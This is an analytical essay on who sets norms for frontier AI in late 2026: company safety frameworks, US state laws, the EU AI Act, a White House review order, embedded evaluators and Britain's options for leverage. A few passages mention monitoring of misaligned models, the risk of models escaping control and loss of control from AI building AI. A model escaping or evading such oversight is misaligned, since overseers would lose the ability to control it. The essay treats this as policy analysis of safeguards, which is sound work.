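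No developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because of an institute's findings. Some may have done so quietly, since a company has little reason to advertise that it postponed a launch for two weeks to fix a fault, and an institute that wants to see the next model has little reason to embarrass the company. In the best-known case of a developer withholding a model in connection with an institute, Anthropic reportedly denied the British testers access to Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had never before excluded them from its pre-release testing.

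## Who is setting the norms for frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, the companies that build frontier AI still write most of the detailed safety rules they follow. California and the European Union can now punish a company for breaking some of those rules, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to do the same. The White House has considerable influence over who sees a new American model first. Outside the EU, no safety institute can write a rule that binds a developer.

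### The companies' own frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, with advice from the testing group METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Under these frameworks, companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, one threshold might be the point where a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training trying to make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model is close to this point, the company must add protections before releasing it, such as filters for dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights.

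The company can also rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is sensible, since one company's caution does little good once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, but it means the least careful developer could lower the standard for others.

### California, New York and Illinois

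California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gave the frameworks legal force. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). They must publish a framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

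California law requires developers to keep their safety promises but doesn't set how much they must promise. Suppose a developer promises that two outside teams will attack its safeguards before every release. If it launches a model after only one team has tried, California can seek a fine. But the developer could delete the promise before the launch, as long as it publishes the new version of its commitments and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small. At $1 million, it is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

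New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold. It follows California's model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers can already register with the state.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement is the biggest step beyond California's law, because an outsider will have to check what the company says about itself. How strict the audits are will depend largely on who picks the auditor, since a company that chooses its own can avoid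 the strict ones, as some manufacturers did under the Common Criteria.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models put on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

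An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission can already enforce.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details of the Act. Independent experts drafted it after hearing from about a thousand participants, including the companies. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

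The code also relies on frameworks that the companies write, and each signatory proposes its own limits on acceptable risk. It tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term. European officials, unlike California's, can judge a framework inadequate and ask for a better one, backed by the threat of much larger fines.

### Early access for the White House

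On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability within 60 days. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies also set the threshold above which the arrangement covers a model.

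Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The government had wanted up to 90 days with each model, but the final order gives it 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

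Formally, a developer can refuse a voluntary review. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order disclaims any power to create a licensing system. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two best models. A company that saw this would hesitate to refuse a review.

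Officials finished the detailed rules for these reviews in August but kept them from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in mid-October, when the rules were still unpublished. Outsiders could not tell which models the system covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question mattered to Britain's institute because Washington had temporarily objected to British testing.

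The White House also has a public agreement with the industry. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it asks for four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. There is no legal penalty for breaking it. The signatories had mostly promised similar things already, so the accord's main effect may be to make breaking those promises more embarrassing.

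Two proposals would create something more permanent. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry-funded body to test frontier models, based partly on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Testing would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of release in the United States. Faegre Drinker also describes a report that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan. If either goes ahead, the companies will pay for the body that tests their models, and CAISI may have a better-funded rival.

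### Talks with China

American rules do not apply to Chinese developers, so a limit on all frontier models would need Beijing's agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

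Bessent went further, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has announced a limit that a developer would have to obey. The hotline could still be useful, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Technical staff could help define the term even if their leaders agree on little else.

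### Evaluators inside the companies

In the newest arrangement, embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, but they work for another organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this the first step in the plan he set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to six people from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact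 confidential information and request a delay.

Redactions can hide the evidence that matters most. To review an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR read five passages that the company had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In October METR reviewed a later report and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low. But examples missing from the public version had persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of METR's concern but could not examine the examples to judge whether it was justified.

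Even so, readers learned more than the company had told them. Anthropic compares the embedded staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner's employer can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep hosting METR's staff.

Neither company chose a national institute for this role. METR is also well funded for a non-profit. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is roughly seven times CAISI's expected budget for 2026. National institutes have secret knowledge about weapons that METR lacks, but they no longer have an obvious advantage in staff or access for judging whether a model might escape control.

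### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei asked in June for mandatory tests of the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published a fuller outline of a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that helps to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

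The speed limit is the most unusual of these. A model that can do much of a developer's research can help produce a stronger model, which then does the research faster still. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, so that people have time to study it. A 90-day wait alone would limit a developer to about four such steps a year. The government could also block training or a release that it thought too dangerous. Amodei does not want development to stop altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

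VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic had recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Amodei argues that voluntary steps like these can spread, because recruits and customers reward a responsible company and its rivals then copy it. That may be true of a practice that puts a company at little disadvantage, but a company that waits 90 days while its competitors carry on could lose its lead. Amodei accepts that only a law can make everybody comply.

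Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, usually to keep competitors out. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, but might force a start-up to close.

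Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold like this covers more companies over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, when it will be far behind the frontier.

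California has avoided much of this problem by adding a revenue test to a higher computing threshold. The objection therefore seems a better argument for careful drafting than for having no law. But a small developer exempt from the law could still release a dangerous model that anyone can download and alter.

The speed limit would not obviously benefit Anthropic either. It would restrict the few companies that use their strongest models to build stronger ones, and leave most start-ups alone. It could still protect the leaders from one another, because if everyone waits equally long, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026) raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, from the opposite side to Sacks. Karpf wants stronger regulation but argues that Anthropic's chief executive is a poor choice to design the rules, because the company is winning the race and preparing to sell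 shares to the public.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. This would spare small companies the cost of advance approval and give every developer a reason to be careful. But courts act after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible could pay.

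The capture argument also applies to current arrangements. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the largest developers have seen the government's rules for reviewing models, while open-source developers were largely left to guess. If the rules were in a published law, a start-up could at least read them and lobby against them.

### What the rule-makers took from the institutes

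The EU's code is the clearest case of borrowing from Britain's institute. Two of the vice-chairs who led work on the code's safety parts, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had been involved in the institute's early days. They served as independent experts, so the British government had no say in what they wrote. But they had worked out how a state might test frontier models, and the code they helped to draft has legal consequences for the companies that make those models.

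METR stopped developing its own testing software and moved to Inspect, which the British institute wrote. METR can therefore use British methods when it reports from inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but it decides what to measure and what the results mean.

The state laws draw less on the institutes' work. Legislators chose the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 does, however, require a large developer to explain how its framework takes account of national and international standards. If CAISI or another public body wrote a good standard for testing a model's biological knowledge, developers would have to say what they had done about it, though they could still decide to do very little.

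British ministers influenced the companies' frameworks more than British testers did. The government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following year, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. Ministers had a similar but smaller influence in November 2026, when Hassabis endorsed Andy Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI. The institute's letter had helped Burnham to make that call, but Hassabis, as a chief executive, gave up very little by agreeing with a principle.

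Of all the rule-makers, the White House has the most immediate power over American developers, and it put the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in charge of its classified threshold. CAISI may contribute, but it is not in charge. One proposed federal framework would give it a larger role by requiring a CAISI evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if the deadline passed before testing was finished. CAISI, which is short of staff, would then be legally required to test every frontier model without the practical means to do it properly.

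### How far the developers resemble IBM

The closest parallel with the mainframe era is that developers control information outsiders need. Outside evaluators wait for a developer to give them the right version of a model, much as makers of compatible disks once waited for IBM's interface details. The European Commission responded by setting IBM a deadline for disclosing those details, and the AI Act's right of access is a tougher version of the same remedy.

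In both periods, governments have also turned the leading companies' own practices into official rules. The US government once based a federal standard on IBM's interface, and California now enforces frameworks that each developer wrote for itself. This approach saves legislators much work and keeps them from requiring things companies cannot do, but it means they start from what the companies were already willing to do.

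The parallel with System/360 does not extend to customers. System/360's users were tied to IBM by their own programs, but a safety norm need not tie anyone to a supplier. A hospital that uses Claude can switch to an OpenAI model whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for biological weapons risks in the same way. OpenAI can copy a threshold from Anthropic's framework without buying anything or asking permission.

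A public institute with no products could write the safety test that everybody uses, because a good test does not need an installed base of customers before others can adopt it. But IBM's installed base also gave other manufacturers a strong reason to follow its rules, since an incompatible disk drive was very hard to sell. A developer that drops a safety test loses no compatibility and may get its model to market sooner. Unless a law, a large buyer or an insurer requires the test, keeping it is mainly the developer's choice.

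## What could turn research standing into leverage?

Britain's AI Security Institute has expert testers and a good reputation, but developers can still refuse its requests. British politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to change this. Parliament could legally require developers to grant access, or ministers could help develop companies and chips that other countries need. Middle powers could agree to require the same tests. Britain could also use its year chairing the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement.

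### A legal right to test and stop models

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI. Several concern the period before release. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, and no public body has a statutory right to examine a model. Developers do not have to show that a model is safe or allow independent checks of their claims, and they face too few controls on how they train models and use them internally. After release, they have no duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a model's use. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability for harm, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights.

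The committee thinks no single law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted regulations with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty could be especially useful to the institute. Because Parliament can't list every danger in advance, a court or regulator would have to decide which precautions a careful developer should have taken, and the institute's published tests would be an obvious guide.

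A right of access could work much like the EU AI Office's. A developer that planned to sell a model in Britain would notify a regulator, and the institute would test the model for a set period. If the testers found a serious danger, the regulator could order the developer to fix it or keep the model off the British market. The main limit on such a law, as the committee recognises, is that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Britain could stop them selling a model to British customers but not releasing it elsewhere.

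The idea has support in Parliament. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but ministers have been less definite since. In a September 2026 letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

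Ritchie makes the fullest argument for a regulator in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, would start by enforcing what companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024, including testing before release. Companies could hardly call these duties impossible. Ritchie also argues that rules for models can mean less regulation overall. If the government wants chatbots to resist attempts to get around their safeguards, it can require this of a handful of developers, who know how to do it, rather than of thousands of businesses that use the models and mostly can't change them.

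Ritchie accepts that developers might be less open with the institute if Britain also had a regulator, and would therefore keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they could share. Those limits could also prevent the regulator from learning about a danger the institute had found.

Voluntary cooperation may not last either. Ritchie points out that if the institute warns a company about a risk, people later harmed by the model could use the warning in a negligence claim. A company with a dangerous model might therefore prefer that nobody tested it. Britain also temporarily lost access to some new models in September, even though it had not passed any law. Kelly reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for the models to be held back, and that a senior official described this as American policy for every new frontier model.

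A British legal duty to share models might have helped in September, when the White House was only making a request, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that the law required them to share. The duty would not help against an American export order. A company given contradictory orders by the two governments would almost certainly obey the American one, because its headquarters and most of its computers are in the United States, and it might leave the British market to avoid breaking British law.

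Developers might also launch their models later in Britain, or not at all, if they decided it was too much trouble. Ritchie replies that a regulator need not block models automatically, and that the option to do so would give Britain bargaining power. This seems right for harms that happen where the customer lives, such as a chatbot talking to children about sex. It is less convincing for the worst dangers. If someone abroad uses a model to make a contagious virus, banning the model in Britain won't keep the virus out. For those dangers, a British law is much more useful if it also changes what developers release elsewhere.

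### What a small market can buy

An invented example helps show how much a British order could achieve. Suppose a new model adds $10 billion a year to a developer's sales, 4 per cent of them in Britain, and a British regulator wants 30 more days for tests. The developer can delay the launch everywhere or only in Britain.

Thirty days of worldwide sales are worth about $820 million ($10 billion × 30/365), of which British sales make up about $33 million. The developer therefore saves about $790 million by launching on time everywhere else, and would delay the worldwide launch only if launching separately in Britain cost more than that.

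A separate launch would usually cost far less than $790 million. Companies can use billing addresses and internet connections to tell roughly where their customers are, and they already release some models later in Europe than in the United States. Separating customers was much harder for Anthropic in June because the American order depended on people's nationality, wherever they lived. A British rule about customers in Britain would be easier to follow.

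The calculation leaves out some costs of waiting and some costs of going ahead. During a delay, customers might switch permanently to a rival, which would make the developer even less willing to wait. But if it launched the model abroad after British experts had publicly called it dangerous, it might lose foreign customers or attract other regulators' attention. If governments, insurers and large companies elsewhere trusted the institute's judgement, a British objection could cost a developer far more than $33 million.

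Britain also has more leverage when its request would cost the developer less than a delay. Suppose giving the institute a month of access while the developer finishes its own tests costs the developer $5 million in staff time and computing, and refusing would mean losing the British market, worth $400 million a year in sales. The developer would then have reason to grant access even to keep a much smaller market.

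Fixes are a harder case. A developer that can cheaply close a gap in a model's safeguards will probably do so for all customers, because a separate British version would be a nuisance to maintain. But if the fix is a stricter filter, and its refusals of harmless questions would cut worldwide sales by 1 per cent, or $100 million a year, the developer might add it only for British customers.

A statute would give legal force to tests the institute already knows how to run, but Britain's market would still be small. Britain's position would be closer to Sweden's when it passed its data protection law in 1973 than to the European Union's when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Sweden's law mattered abroad mainly because other countries copied it.

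### British companies and British chips

Access laws do not address Britain's lack of a leading AI developer of its own. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to the think tank RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) argued that a country needs to be "an indispensable partner" in the world's technology to have real leverage. As technology secretary, Kendall pointed out that five companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In the July essay *24 Months*, Kendall wrote that to have "a seat at the table", Britain needed globally leading companies.

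Kendall's main evidence was the department's effort to make social media safer for children, which meant negotiating with companies whose headquarters, incentives and lawmakers were "an ocean away". Kendall wanted AI companies that "answer to Britain", including one worth a trillion pounds.

Public money would cover a small part of the cost. A new fund called Sovereign AI has £500 million to invest in British companies, and can offer them time on public supercomputers and quick visas for foreign researchers. Its first investments went to Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. The Ministry of Defence has set aside £400 million to buy from British innovators. Another £100 million goes to computing research, half of it for a laboratory where start-ups can test new AI chips. Kendall expected worldwide sales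 of AI chips to reach a trillion dollars a year in the early 2030s, so a British share of 5 per cent would bring in $50 billion a year.

In July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that this would produce influence through a "ladder of strategic leverage", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Britain would first secure enough of what it cannot make, such as Nvidia's chips, and then buy from several suppliers so that none could dictate terms. It would build its own products only in selected fields, including chips for running trained models, AI for discovering drugs and materials, and some uses in defence and health. It would not spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model.

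This is a sensible industrial policy, and if Britain spread its money more widely, it would probably have nothing good enough to sell. But it means Britain is not trying to gain control of any of the developers whose models most need testing, so its leverage would have to come from supplying something those developers need.

A British chip might turn research standing into leverage if developers had no good alternative and the government could attach conditions to its sale. Narayan's own strategy makes the first requirement harder to meet. Britain wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one, and large developers will probably want the same. A British chip company could then sell very well and still be easy to replace.

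Kendall supported the plan for chips with a list of British firsts, including the first programmable computer and the first commercial one. The list is fair evidence that British engineers can design good hardware, but those machines gave Britain very little say over the rules of computing. Later successes didn't give the state much control either. ICL was too small to set standards for anyone but its own customers, and Arm, whose designs are in almost every smartphone, decides for itself who gets a licence.

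A company founded in Britain may also stop answering to Britain. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In *24 Months*, Kendall complained that earlier British companies had "sold early" or moved abroad, and wanted a stronger competition authority to protect the next ones. Ministers can block some sales, but a company with customers and investors worldwide will still care what other governments want.

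The social media example is weaker than it looks, because a government does not seem to need a leading company to make rules. The United States had nearly all the large social media companies and still did not pass a general privacy law, partly because companies can lobby against rules they dislike. The European Union had none of them but changed how they handled personal data. Having a leading company brings in taxes and jobs and may help a government understand the industry, but it can also make the government more reluctant to impose rules.

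Purchasing could give Britain leverage much sooner. Britain could set a condition for every supplier, as the American government did with COBOL, rather than favour British companies, as Kendall wanted and as ministers once did with ICL. Hospitals, ministries and the armed forces could refuse to buy any frontier model that the institute had not tested before release. The government could put this condition in its contracts without waiting for a new AI law.

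Suppose, again with invented figures, that British public bodies would spend $100 million a year on a developer's new model, and that giving the institute access would cost the developer $5 million. If ministers made access a condition of purchase, the developer would have good reason to agree. The institute would then have the kind of committed buyers that helped the Common Criteria and GSM to spread. The threat not to buy would weaken once hospitals relied on a particular model for their daily work, because refusing its successor would disrupt patient care. Ministers would therefore have to set the condition early, while they are also telling every department to adopt AI quickly.

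### Shared tests among middle powers

Britain is a small customer by itself, but it could act with other countries. In the April speech, Kendall proposed working more closely with middle powers on investment and security. Britain already had partnerships covering AI or related technologies with Canada, Japan and Germany. Kendall wanted cooperation on AI to follow the example of a group of 13 countries that work together on quantum technology and coordinate some of their investment. Kendall also wanted allies to share research and experience in evaluating AI models.

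A roundtable summary from the British Foreign Policy Group's *The UK's position in the international AI landscape* describes research by Vidya Ramesh, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who similarly concluded that Britain should seek deeper AI partnerships. Ramesh also looked at how Britain could signal to governments and companies which kinds it wanted.

Institutes could go beyond sharing methods and recognise each other's test results. A system modelled on the Common Criteria might start with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Their institutes would agree on a set of tests and on how much computing power to allow for each attempt. One institute would test each new model, perhaps with observers from another, and send the others a confidential report. Each government could then decide whether to allow or buy the model without repeating the tests.

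Developers would benefit too. Five separate evaluations would mean answering five sets of questions and giving five groups of outsiders access to an unreleased model, and any of them might leak something. A single evaluation would be cheaper and more secure. American manufacturers accepted the Common Criteria for much the same reason.

The coalition would also have a larger market. If it made up 30 per cent of the imaginary developer's sales, the figures would change as follows.

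| Invented example | Britain alone | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's sales | 4% | 30% |
| Sales lost in a 30-day delay there | $33 million | $247 million |
| Sales saved by launching on time elsewhere | $789 million | $575 million |
| Yearly sales at risk if the developer stays out | $400 million | $3 billion |

A developer would now delay its worldwide launch if launching separately cost more than about $575 million, which is lower than $789 million but still far above the likely cost. If a separate launch cost $50 million, the coalition would need about 94 per cent of sales to delay the launch everywhere, which is impossible without the United States. The last row shows the coalition's real advantage. A developer might do without Britain for a year, but giving up $3 billion to avoid a test would be hard to justify to its shareholders.

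Reaching 30 per cent would probably require the European Union. Britain could not sign up France and Germany separately, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models for all the member states. But the Commission might ask the British institute to do some of its evaluations, and European law would then back the institute's findings. The Commission might doubt that another government's institute was independent enough, especially one that depends on developers' goodwill, but the possibility seems worth more to Britain than another agreement to exchange research.

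A coalition of this kind could easily break up, because each member gains by admitting a model early. If Japan allowed a new model on the first day and the others waited a month, Japanese companies would have a head start. Members also differ in how much testing they can pay for, and no government will share all its weapons secrets with its partners, so countries would need to trust the British results without seeing all the evidence. The Common Criteria were hard to judge from outside for the same reason.

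Britain may also have a commercial reason to try. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the service of checking AI systems for others. British testers would then gain foreign customers and more influence over how people build AI. But private testers who depend on developers for their income would have the same conflict of interest that weakened the Common Criteria.

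### The Manchester Compact

None of these measures could stop an American or Chinese developer from using a dangerous model inside its own laboratory. A model that helps researchers build its successor may have no foreign customers, so other countries would have no sales to threaten. They could refuse to buy the developer's other products unless it allowed inspections, but they would be asking it to expose its most valuable work. The institute's letter of 29 November was about this use of AI, which only the government where the laboratory is located can regulate directly.

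Andy Burnham hopes to reach those governments through diplomacy. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants countries to agree to during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The Prime Minister's Office describes them in very general terms. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it is going wrong and intervene. The second is openness, which means developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Under the third, independent experts would check whether developers are managing those risks. The fourth is that AI should serve good purposes such as medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

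The second and third principles are the easiest to turn into rules. Several American states have already set deadlines for reporting incidents, so a compact could choose one of them. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be embedded in the companies' laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow this. The first principle is much harder to apply. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a far more capable system would stay under control, so every country could sign the principle and still disagree about whether a particular model complied.

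Burnham said that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and described its role as convening other countries. The G20 presidency suits that role because the holder hosts the meetings and has a large influence over the agenda and first drafts, and because both the United States and China are members. But the G20 works by consensus, so any large member can weaken a text it dislikes, and its declarations are not legally binding. The presidency also lasts only a year.

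Before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). President Trump has since spoken of "joint guardrails" with China, so his government may be willing to sign a statement of principles. Burnham could make that easier by having existing institutes, including the American CAISI, check developers.

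Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China. Limits on what happens inside laboratories clearly require both countries, since an agreement without them would leave out most of the companies that matter. The need is less clear for the other principles, because a coalition of large customers could require incident reports and independent checks from any company that wanted to sell to them, whether or not its home government had signed.

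In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and two colleagues at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, had been gloomier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis, once doing nothing had become too harmful. If so, Britain's most useful work in 2027 may be to prepare texts and tests that governments could adopt quickly. An institute is well suited to this, because it can define a reportable incident or write a test long before leaders agree that they need one. But a crisis could also make governments act separately, as the United States did in June when it suddenly restricted Anthropic's models.

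The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure a global convention in 2027. A convention could bind the states that joined it, but others would need a reason to join. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty gave them one, because countries outside it risked losing data-processing work. The four guardrails do not yet create a comparable disadvantage for countries that stay out. Members could create one by agreeing to buy frontier models only from developers that accept the compact's checks.

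British ministers will seek common safeguards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids making models harder to launch in Britain than in neighbouring countries, and a British law written now might not fit a later international agreement.

Data protection developed in the opposite order, with Hesse and Sweden passing laws years before the treaty. Ritchie argues for acting first on AI too, because a country with its own rules enters a negotiation with more to trade and better evidence of what works. Britain could do this on a modest scale by giving the institute a legal right of access, which would be a small burden on developers, while negotiating over anything that would delay a release.
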